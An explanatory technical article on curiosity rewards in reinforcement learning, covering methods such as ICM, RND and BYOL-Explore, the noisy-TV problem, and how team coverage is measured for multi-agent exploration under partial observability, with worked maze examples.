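# Curiosity rewards in multi-agent exploration: do signals based on predictive uncertainty produce useful coverage under partial observability?

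## The exploration problem, partial views and teams

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes from its own experience and adds to its score when it meets, or reduces, uncertainty about what it will observe next. Researchers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, mostly for tasks whose own feedback is too rare for trial and error alone to work. The idea goes back to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, and researchers have since applied it to teams of simulated rovers or rescue robots that search an area together while each sees only the part around it. In a team, the reward is meant to get members into places that none of them has seen yet. When they do reach such places, it is often hard to tell whether the curiosity reward or something else in the training was responsible.

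### Rewards too rare to find

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. As Yuan explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the aim of learning is a policy that maximises the expected *return*. The return is the sum of future rewards, with the next reward counted in full, the one after it multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on.

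Many experiments use the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the baseline. It trains an actor network to pick actions and a critic network to estimate the return, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

PPO and related algorithms learn from differences in return. When the *extrinsic reward*, the reward given by the task, is *sparse*, random behaviour almost never reaches it, so nearly every attempt returns zero and there are almost no differences to learn from. The agent then depends on chance to find the reward for the first time. One common way to add randomness is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best but takes a random action with a small probability ε.

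The DeepSea benchmark shows how badly random exploration can fail. In the version described in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), the agent starts in the top-left cell of an N × N grid. Each step takes it one row down and one column to the left or right, so an episode (one attempt from start to finish) lasts N steps. A treasure worth +1 lies at the bottom right, and the agent reaches it only by moving right at every step, which is one of $2^N$ possible action sequences. A random policy therefore succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes for N = 10 and about once in a billion for N = 30. Each move to the right also carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so until the agent finds the treasure, the only feedback it gets favors moving left. ε-greedy does little better. According to *EUBRL* (2025), it may need exponentially many episodes on this problem.

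Video games pose the same difficulty over more steps. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb down a ladder, move left to collect a key for 100 points, and carry it back to a door for another 300.

An *intrinsic reward* gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The agent computes it from its own experience, so it is available at every step, whether or not the task has paid anything. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard sum:

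$$r = r_{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The weight β sets the size of the intrinsic reward relative to the task reward, and choosing it well is itself a problem. The simplest intrinsic reward is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, so the agent receives 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. Curiosity rewards replace the count with a quantity from a *predictive model*, a network trained to predict the next observation, or features of it, from the current observation and action. The *prediction error* is the distance between the model's prediction and what the agent then observes.

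The policy that maximises the sum of the task reward and an added reward may not maximise the task reward alone. Yuan notes that an added reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the discounted value of some fixed function at the next state minus that function's value at the current state, but that intrinsic rewards need not take this form.

### Partial views and teams

Under *partial observability*, an agent's observation does not reveal the full state, as when a robot sees only the room it stands in, so different places can look the same. Kayal and colleagues include a large empty room among their test environments partly for this reason. An agent gets identical observations at different positions there, so a reward that counts observations treats a new position as one already visited. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory, so that it chooses its action from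 its *history*, the sequence of its past observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

The standard model of a cooperating team under these conditions is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or *Dec-POMDP*. Amato defines it as a tuple

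$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

in which I is the set of agents and S the set of states. Each agent i has its own actions $A_i$ and its own possible observations $O_i$. The function T gives the probability that the agents' combined actions lead from one state to another, and R gives the reward, a single number for the whole team. O gives the probability of each *joint observation*, that is, the observations of all team members at one moment taken together. H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor. The shared reward makes the problem cooperative, and the private observations make it hard, since each agent must act without knowing what its teammates have seen.

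Even a small problem has many joint policies. With two agents, four actions each, two possible observations and three steps, each agent has about $2^3 = 8$ histories to tell apart and hence $4^8 = 65{,}536$ deterministic policies. The team has the square of that, about 4.3 billion. The time to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, whereas it grows only polynomially for a single agent that sees everything.

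In this definition, every reward is a team reward. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) uses an extended version in which each agent also receives an individual reward at every step, while the sparse team reward arrives only at the end of the episode. Curiosity is added through the individual reward.

Most methods train such teams by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's data and even the true state, but afterwards each policy acts only on its own agent's history. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this training typically takes place in a simulator. In *MAPPO* (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a widely used example, each agent has its own actor, and a central critic with access to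 the whole team's information estimates the return. Curiosity rewards suit this arrangement because they also exist only during training, so an algorithm can compute one agent's reward from its teammates' observations without the agent needing those observations to act.

### Ignorance and randomness

A predictive model can fail for two reasons. One is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would remove. The other is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data is collected. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this much older distinction with an unfamiliar coin. A thousand flips would settle whether the coin is fair, but nobody could still say how the next flip will land.

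Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, splits cleanly along this line. If Y is the next flip and J the unknown fact about the coin, then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid J) + I(J;Y)$$

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, the information that J and Y share, is the epistemic part. Suppose the coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. The chance of heads is 3/4, and the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would face one bit of uncertainty with the fair coin and none with the two-headed one, 0.5 on average, so 0.31 bits are epistemic. Now the coin comes up tails. It must be fair, the epistemic part drops to zero, and the total *rises* to one full bit. The observer has learned everything there is to learn and predicts worse than before.

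Whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from, and for an agent in a maze that depends on where it goes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places. Observations at the first are fair coin flips that carry no information about anything else, while a hidden bit fixes what an observer would see at the second. An observer who stays at the first place remains one full bit uncertain about the second, however much data it collects, but a single look at the second place removes that uncertainty. The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on context. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a model with different inputs may be able to learn what another model must treat as chance.

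### A six-room maze

Two agents search a maze for a prize. The maze has six rooms that open off one corridor, numbered 1 to 6 from the entrance, and the prize is in room 6. The team receives an extrinsic reward of 1 when either agent enters room 6 and nothing before that. Each agent sees only the room it is in.

The prediction error follows a simple rule. In an ordinary room it is 8 on the first visit and halves with each visit after that, so the nth visit gives

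$$e(n) = 8 / 2^{\,n-1}$$

or 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. Room 3 has a wall that flickers at random, and there the error is 5 on every visit, the first and the hundredth alike. An ordinary room's error is all epistemic and sinks towards zero. The 5 in room 3 is all aleatoric. It is a *noise floor*, the error that remains after the model has learned all it can. If the agents train one shared model, a visit by either of them halves the error for both; if they train separate models, each agent starts from 8 in every ordinary room. Random search would solve a maze this small quickly enough, but its rewards are easy to work out by hand.

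### Measuring what a team has seen

*Coverage* is how much of the reachable environment an agent has visited, as a count or share of distinct states. *Team coverage* takes all agents' visits together and counts overlaps once. *State entropy* also registers how evenly the visits fall. If d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, then

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s)$$

The entropy of state visits is zero when every visit goes to the same state and highest when all states are visited equally often. For six rooms, the maximum is 2.58 bits. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gave an algorithm for finding policies that maximise this entropy.

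With several agents, we must decide whose visits the formula counts. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, consider each agent's own distribution, the joint distribution over combinations of positions, and a *mixture*, the average of the agents' own distributions. The mixture corresponds most naturally to team coverage, and the table applies it to three ways the two agents might each use four visits.

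| Agent A's rooms | Agent B's rooms | Coverage (A; B) | Team coverage | Team state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3/6; 3/6 | 4/6 | 2.00 bits |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3/6; 3/6 | 3/6 | 1.50 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 2/6; 3/6 | 4/6 | 1.55 bits |

In the top row, rooms 1 to 4 get two of the eight visits each, so every share is 1/4 and the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. In the middle row, agent B visits the same rooms as agent A. Each agent's own coverage is the same as in the top row, so measuring the agents separately can't reveal the waste. The bottom row has the same team coverage as the top one, but five of the eight visits go to room 1 and the entropy falls. Hao and colleagues describe how agents end up duplicating each other's visits, as in the middle row. Once one agent has seen room A and the other room B, the team has nothing left to find,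 yet each agent still adds to its own tally by entering the room its teammate has already searched.

A team's visits can have high entropy even if it misses an important room. If the team spreads its visits evenly over rooms 1 to 5 and never enters room 6, where the prize is, it scores 2.32 bits, 90% of the maximum. Yuan makes the general point by treating full coverage as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every coupon at least once. With six equally likely rooms, it takes 14.7 visits on average to see them all. As the probability of one room approaches zero, the expected number of visits grows without limit, while the entropy stays fairly high.

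The joint distribution has a different drawback in its size. Two agents in six rooms have 36 combinations of positions, and ten agents have about 60 million. Aydeniz and colleagues stress that estimates of how novel a joint observation is become less accurate as that number grows.

Experiments in larger spaces use versions of the same measures. In *Learning Efficient Multi-Agent Cooperative Visual Exploration* (2021), which uses indoor scenes, a 5 × 5 centimetre floor cell counts as covered once it has appeared in any agent's depth image, and the measures include the number of steps to 90% coverage. *Efficient Q-Learning over Visit Frequency Maps for Multi-agent Exploration of Unknown Environments* (2023) adds an overlap ratio, the area that more than one agent explored divided by the total area explored, which is 2/4 in the top row of the table. Under partial observability, coverage can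 be counted over positions or over observations, and Kayal and colleagues report the two separately. If rooms 2 and 4 looked identical, a team that entered both would have covered two positions but only one observation.

### Coverage, accuracy and task success

Wide coverage, an accurate predictive model and task success are three different outcomes for a team. An agent that enters room 1 ten times reduces its model's error there to 0.016 but has a coverage of only 1/6. An agent that walks straight to room 6 wins the prize with the same coverage and a poor model. A team that visits rooms 1 to 5 has a coverage of 5/6 but doesn't win the prize.

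The coverage of the training data can affect how accurately a model predicts. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained the same predictive model separately on two data sets, each with the same 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 further episodes collected by a robot policy. The further episodes came from an early version of the policy with higher coverage in one set, and from the final version with lower coverage in the other. The higher-coverage data gave lower error on held-out episodes at every prediction horizon and on both tasks.

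The link is looser for state entropy, which does not distinguish informative visits from uninformative ones. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which every policy that maximises state entropy ends up staying in a random state, where the agent learns nothing about how the environment works.

Higher coverage also does not reliably lead to higher reward. Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards with plain PPO in small grid worlds with partial views, over 40 million frames and five random seeds. One of the four, DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), rewards an agent for skills that a second network can tell apart. When the agents received symbolic grids rather than images, DIAYN reached the highest coverage of both positions and observations in every type of environment except the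 empty room, but it earned a lower average return than plain PPO. DIAYN trained without the task reward for 25 million of its frames, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Better prediction does not guarantee better task performance either. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that more varied action data improved a model's predictions of how three simulated control tasks respond to actions. However, the confidence interval for the gain in task performance included zero in all eight planning comparisons, so it is unclear whether the better predictions helped.

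*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) used controls that most studies of curiosity lack. Agents in two interactive text environments received extra training in predicting their next observation, while control agents received either the wrong observations as targets or random rewards. Using the correct targets instead of the wrong ones had a large effect on prediction accuracy but a much smaller one on task performance. Training on random rewards widened coverage. If agents trained with a curiosity signal cover more than agents with no added reward, that is therefore weak evidence for that particular signal, unless the experiment also includes agents given random rewards.

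## Rewarding prediction error, and why it draws agents to noise

The simplest curiosity reward is proportional to prediction error, an approach that *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces to one of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. The epistemic part of the error leads the agent to places it has seldom visited and shrinks as the predictive model learns them. The aleatoric part, which comes from randomness, never shrinks. Since 2017, much of the work on this kind of reward has focused on what the model should predict, partly in the hope of reducing the effect of randomness.

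### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

An agent that sees images could try to predict every pixel of the next one. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be in the next frame, so the error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect the agent. A better model would predict only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

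Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), looks for such a model with three networks:

- The *encoder* φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its *features*. In their 3-D experiments it reduced four greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels to 288 features.
- The *inverse model* g takes the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them.
- The *forward model* f takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features.

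With $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at step t, the two predictions are

$$\hat a_t = g(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})), \qquad \hat\phi(o_{t+1}) = f(\phi(o_t), a_t)$$

and the intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose there are two features and η is 1. If the forward model predicts (0.5, 1) and the agent observes (0.5, 3), the reward is ½ × 2² = 2.

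The inverse model shapes the encoder but does not appear in that formula. To identify the action, it needs features that capture what the action changed, such as the position of a wall after a turn. Moving leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. As *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out, only the inverse model's error trains the encoder, while the forward model treats the next features as a fixed target. If the forward model's error also trained the encoder, the encoder could eliminate that error by giving every observation the same features, and the reward would vanish everywhere. The policy is a separate network with its own encoder, so ICM can change the agent's behaviour only through the reward.

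Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a nine-room maze and received +1 for finding it. The learning algorithm was A3C, an actor-critic method older than PPO. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never succeeded and A3C with ICM always did. A version of ICM that predicted pixels also solved this task. From 350 steps away, only the full ICM reached the vest, in two of three runs. Pathak and colleagues also ran a control that is rare in this literature, replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from three kinds of distribution. None of those agents reached the vest.

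With no task reward, ICM agents walked between rooms and sometimes crossed the whole VizDoom map. In Super Mario Bros. they got through about 30% of the first level. Jumping a pit a little further on takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in never observes the level beyond it.

### Random Network Distillation

A curiosity reward does not have to involve the future or the agent's actions. Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, uses two networks that both look at the same observation. The *target network* f starts with random weights and never trains. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The *predictor network* $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to output the same numbers. The reward is the squared distance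 between the two outputs at the observation the agent has just reached:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

To check that this error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell steadily as they included more examples of it in training.

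This is why the reward behaves like a visit count. Each visit adds a training example and lowers the error at that observation. It also lowers the error at observations that look similar. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, work this out for idealised networks of infinite width. If the predictor trains on a single observation $x_0$, its error ε at any observation x changes at the rate

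$$\frac{d\epsilon(x)}{dt} = -\Theta(x, x_0)\,\epsilon(x_0)$$

where Θ measures how much a training step on $x_0$ moves the network's output at x. At $x_0$ itself the error decays exponentially. An observation that closely resembles $x_0$ starts with nearly the same error and has a large Θ, so its error falls as well. Where Θ is close to zero, the error hardly moves. The count is "soft" because a visit to one place counts in part as a visit to every place that looks like it.

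Zanger and colleagues also prove that once training has converged, the expected squared error is proportional to the variance of the predictions of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. This variance is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. At convergence, however, the error is zero at every observation in the training data, no matter how often the agent has visited it. Any gradual decline over repeated visits must therefore come from incomplete training.

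So nothing fixes the rate at which the reward falls. A true count bonus that started at 8 would give 8, 5.7, 4.6 and 4 on the first four visits, and RND might fall faster or slower. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) makes this criticism and proposes a network that learns a count. At every visit, the algorithm draws a new list of coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict it. The network predicts best when it outputs the average of all the lists drawn for that observation, and after n visits the expected square of each entry in that average is 1/n. After two visits, for instance, the two flips for an entry agree half the time (average ±1, square 1) and cancel half the time (average 0, square 0), so the expected square is 1/2.

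Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, found that RND's reward for a position can rise during training, whereas a count bonus can only fall. They trained an agent on RND rewards alone in a small square world where it observed its own coordinates, and at some positions the reward was higher after 20 episodes than after 10. The policy also failed to keep up with the changing reward. By episode 20, the trained agent collected 0.62 in RND reward per episode, while an agent that moved at random would have collected 21.5.

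RND nevertheless gave strong results in games. Burda and colleagues compared it with plain PPO and with a reward based on forward-prediction error. The forward-error reward was like ICM's, except that its model predicted the random network's output for the next observation. They kept the rest of the system the same, so the difference between the two curiosity rewards comes from the prediction problem alone. Most of the experiments ran for nearly two billion frames.

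| Game | PPO, no curiosity | Forward error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND clearly outperformed plain PPO on three of the six games. Even without the game's score as a reward, its agents found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. But they did not learn to plan for distant rooms. Finishing the level takes two keys at the end, and an agent that uses its keys on nearby doors, which give an immediate reward, has none left. The RND reward for saving keys was too small to prevent this.

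The reward's effectiveness also depended on the rest of the system. RND agents explored more when the intrinsic return continued past "game over", because a failed jump then no longer ended all future curiosity reward. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, an account of the work for general readers, getting small details right, such as keeping the intrinsic rewards within a predictable range, made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the level.

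### Predicting learned features

In 2022, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, in *BYOL-Explore*, replaced the random target with one that learns. Their agent works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation into features, and a recurrent network (a network with memory) sums up the history so far. This suits partial observability.
2. From that summary, a second recurrent network rolls forward several steps, eight in Atari games and ten in 3-D tasks. It receives the agent's later actions but not the later observations.
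3. A predictor estimates the features of each future observation.
4. The targets for those estimates come from a slow copy of the encoder. After every training step the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder.
5. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors of all earlier predictions of it.

The same error trains the encoder and the recurrent networks. The slow copy starts out random, so the agent begins by predicting random features, much like the forward-error agent in the RND experiments. As the encoder gets better at recording what helps predict the future, the targets improve too.

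BYOL-Explore did well on five of eight 3-D tasks with partial views and beat the human score on four. In these tasks, the agent must handle several objects in the right order to reach an apple. RND and ICM scored nothing on most of them. A version of BYOL-Explore trained on longer sequences beat the human score in all ten of the Atari games that are hardest to explore.

Part of that gain could have come from better features rather than the reward, because the policy shares the encoder and memory with the predictive model. Guo and colleagues tested this on Atari by training the two separately, and the agent still beat RND and ICM. But it lost most of its advantage when they replaced the learned targets with fixed random ones. They did not run the separate version on the 3-D tasks because of the compute it required, so the reward's share of the gain there is less certain.

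### The 2018 study of curiosity without task rewards

ICM's first tests covered two games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents did with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments. These were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks (a four-legged walker and a juggling paddle), a Pong game in which both players were trained on curiosity, and two versions of a 3-D maze.

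They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, since it can give away the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score. Without the end-of-episode signal, losing a life only sends the agent back to the start of the game. The model already predicts the start well, so the curiosity reward there is low, and agents learned to stay alive.

The study mainly compared feature spaces for the forward model, judging them by three properties. *Stable* features do not change during training, *compact* features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, and *sufficient* features keep everything important.

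| What the forward model predicts | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output of a fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features from an inverse model, as in ICM | No | Yes | Maybe |

Pixels did badly everywhere. Autoencoder features did no better than inverse-model or random features and trained less reliably. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents with random features. Inverse-model features beat random features in 55% of the games. The random network's strong performance was surprising at the time. Its one clear weakness appeared when the researchers moved trained agents to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Inverse-model features helped on both new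 levels, but random features helped only on the one with the same colour scheme.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down. In a nine-room maze with a reward of +1 in the room farthest from the start, agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time.

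The 75% figure compares curious agents with an agent that acts at random, which is a low bar. The study also had no control agents trained on random rewards. The study suggests that game design favoured curiosity, because designers tend to put points where new things happen. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents scored lower than the random agent. In Bowling, they did better than agents trained on the game's own score. OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after each strike, so good play earned the agent more curiosity reward.

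### What has changed since 2018

Later comparisons made the gains look smaller. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several curiosity rewards with the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames each. All of them beat ε-greedy exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers had tuned the rewards. But on most of the other games considered hard to explore, the results were not visibly different from ε-greedy's, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was well ahead. On easy games, RND and ICM at best matched ε-greedy. The researchers conclude that some earlier progress may have come from better learning algorithms. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RND, which ran without its special treatment of returns and for about a tenth of the frames in its original experiments.

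Mahankali and colleagues ran the missing control, using a reward that carries no information about novelty. For each training run, they drew a random function Φ of the observation and rewarded the agent with γΦ(next observation) − Φ(current observation), a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. They partly redrew Φ at intervals. This reward matched or beat RND on most of 13 Atari games, which were chosen because RND beats plain PPO on them. RND still did better on Montezuma's Revenge but did worse on Venture.

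This seems to contradict the ICM experiment, in which random rewards never led to the vest, probably because the two kinds of random reward differ. Pathak and colleagues drew rewards from a noise source, so no action earned more than another on average and the policy had nothing to learn. A fixed random function gives the same reward for the same move until the next redraw, so for a while it pushes the agent consistently in some direction. Much of RND's advantage in games may therefore depend more on pushing the agent in some direction than on measuring novelty accurately.

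Later experiments also limit the 2018 finding that random features are good enough. In the BYOL-Explore experiments, agents using fixed random targets solved one 3-D task that is mainly navigation, but failed on tasks that involve handling objects. Researchers still build on prediction error. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for example, computes a robot's curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models. The paper also describes a shift from rewarding raw error towards rewarding improvement, mainly because of noise.

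### The error that remains

Suppose that part of the next observation, s, follows predictably from the past and the agent's action, while another part, z, is random. The model's best guess for z is its average. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o - \hat o \rVert^2 = \lVert s - \hat s \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Training can reduce the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second, the noise floor. Suppose a lamp is randomly on (1) or off (0) at each step, with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every step, however long the model trains. The reward also persists if it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome, which is the large-scale study's general definition. Even a perfect model of the lamp then yields a reward of one bit per step, the entropy of the lamp's state.

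Once the model has learned everything else, Var(z) is the only reward left, so the policy that collects the most reward spends its time where the randomness is greatest. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent in front of a television showing static. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, still cites it as the well-known difficulty with such rewards.

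In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. An agent with a partial view may be unable to tell missing information from randomness.

### Noise that is always there and noise the agent triggers

Whether ICM's features remove the noise depends on what causes it. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of every image in VizDoom with white noise, whatever the agent did. ICM still succeeded every time on the task with the vest 270 steps away. The version that predicted pixels had solved the same task without the noise, but did much worse with it. Noise of equal strength everywhere adds the same amount to the reward in every place, so it should not draw the agent to any one of them. It can still hide useful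 differences in reward between places, which is probably why the pixel version did worse.

ICM avoided this because the noise was independent of the agent's actions. Information about the noise would not have helped the inverse model identify the action, so training did not lead the encoder to keep it.

The inverse model keeps whatever depends on the agent's actions, so it filters out leaves but lets through noise that the agent causes. For example, an agent might have a remote control that switches a television to a random picture. The picture changes only when the agent presses the button, so a change is the best possible evidence of a press, and the inverse model needs to detect it. The encoder processes one observation at a time, so two sets of features can reveal a change only if each records something about which picture is on the screen. The forward model must then predict a random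 feature, and every press produces an error that training cannot remove.

Burda and colleagues created this situation in the large-scale study by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and a curiosity reward computed from either inverse-model or random features. Agents usually learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding it made learning drastically slower with both kinds of features, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The study does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a policy that still acts at random now and then will eventually wander away from the screen and reach the goal, after which it can learn from the task reward.

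Agents don't need a television for this. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained ICM agents in randomly generated 3-D mazes where the standard set of actions included firing a weapon. The agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways the forward model could not predict. In a version without any task reward, the researchers counted how much of the maze the agents covered, as the average over 30 training runs:

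| Reward | Coverage with the fire action | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Episodic curiosity | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for new grid cells | 796 | 795 |

Savinov and colleagues' episodic curiosity method rewards only observations that lie several steps away from anything in the agent's memory, so firing the weapon brings no reward. In the table, ICM's agents covered less than half as much as agents with no reward at all, and taking away the weapon hardly helped. In the videos, the agents without a weapon stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes most of the view. Noise that agents trigger themselves was therefore only part of the problem in these mazes, because prediction error can also stay high where the environment is complicated but not random.

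An agent can find triggered noise even in an ordinary game. Burda and colleagues report that they did not see the problem in the games of their large-scale study, but they did see it in the RND experiments a few months later. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the Atari games in those experiments sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent had just chosen. An agent near the edge of a room therefore cannot know whether one more step will take the character into the next room. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward-error reward ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without curiosity.

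RND does not have this particular weakness. Its target is a fixed function of the observation the agent has reached, so it makes no difference how the agent got there. Once both rooms are familiar, crossing between them earns almost no reward. However, the BYOL-Explore experiments contradict OpenAI's claim that RND is immune to the noisy-TV problem. Guo and colleagues doubled the width of the Atari screen and filled the new half with random grey blocks, which changed each time the agent chose the action that does nothing. RND agents learned to repeat that action and made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. BYOL-Explore, with a larger predictor than usual, coped well.

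The two results are consistent because only some randomness leads back to familiar observations. A room change that may or may not happen has two outcomes, and RND's predictor soon learns both. A screen of 196 blocks with 256 shades each practically never shows the same picture twice, so every picture is new to the predictor, but this novelty is worthless. BYOL-Explore can drop the blocks from its features because they do not help to predict anything later, while RND's random target cannot leave them out. Guo and colleagues warn that their method does not fully handle random environments either, and they ran their Atari tests without the repeated actions that trapped the forward-error agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), one of several recent papers that propose a remedy, still describes reliable exploration near a noisy TV as an open problem.

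### The flickering room

The six-room maze shows how an agent can get stuck in a noisy room. An ordinary room gives a reward of 8 on the first visit, 4 on the second, 2 on the third and so on, while the flickering room 3 always gives 5. An agent cannot know the reward in a room it has never entered. Suppose one agent enters rooms 1, 2 and 3 in turn, then always goes to whichever of the three gave the highest reward on its last visit there.

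| Visit | Room | Reward | Latest reward from rooms 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8, –, – |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8, 8, – |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8, 8, 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4, 8, 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 4, 4, 5 |
| 7 and later | 3 | 5 | 4, 4, 5 |

From the sixth visit on, the agent stays with the flicker in room 3, so its coverage stops at 3/6 and it doesn't find the prize in room 6. A second agent that arrives later and shares the first agent's predictive model now receives a reward of only 2 in each of rooms 1 and 2, so it settles in room 3 as soon as it gets there. Team coverage is still 3/6.

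The flicker hinders exploration because the agent can only compare rooms it has visited. If it expected a reward of 8 from any new room, it would visit rooms 4, 5 and 6 first, collect the prize on the way, and then go back to the flicker. A network that generalises from one new room to the next may learn a similar expectation. Occasional random moves also help, but slowly. If one takes the agent into room 4, the agent receives 8, goes back for another 4, and then returns to room 3, so it may take many such moves before one leads to room 6. In a maze without the flicker, the rewards from all known rooms fall towards zero, so the reward for a single step into a new room stands out far more.

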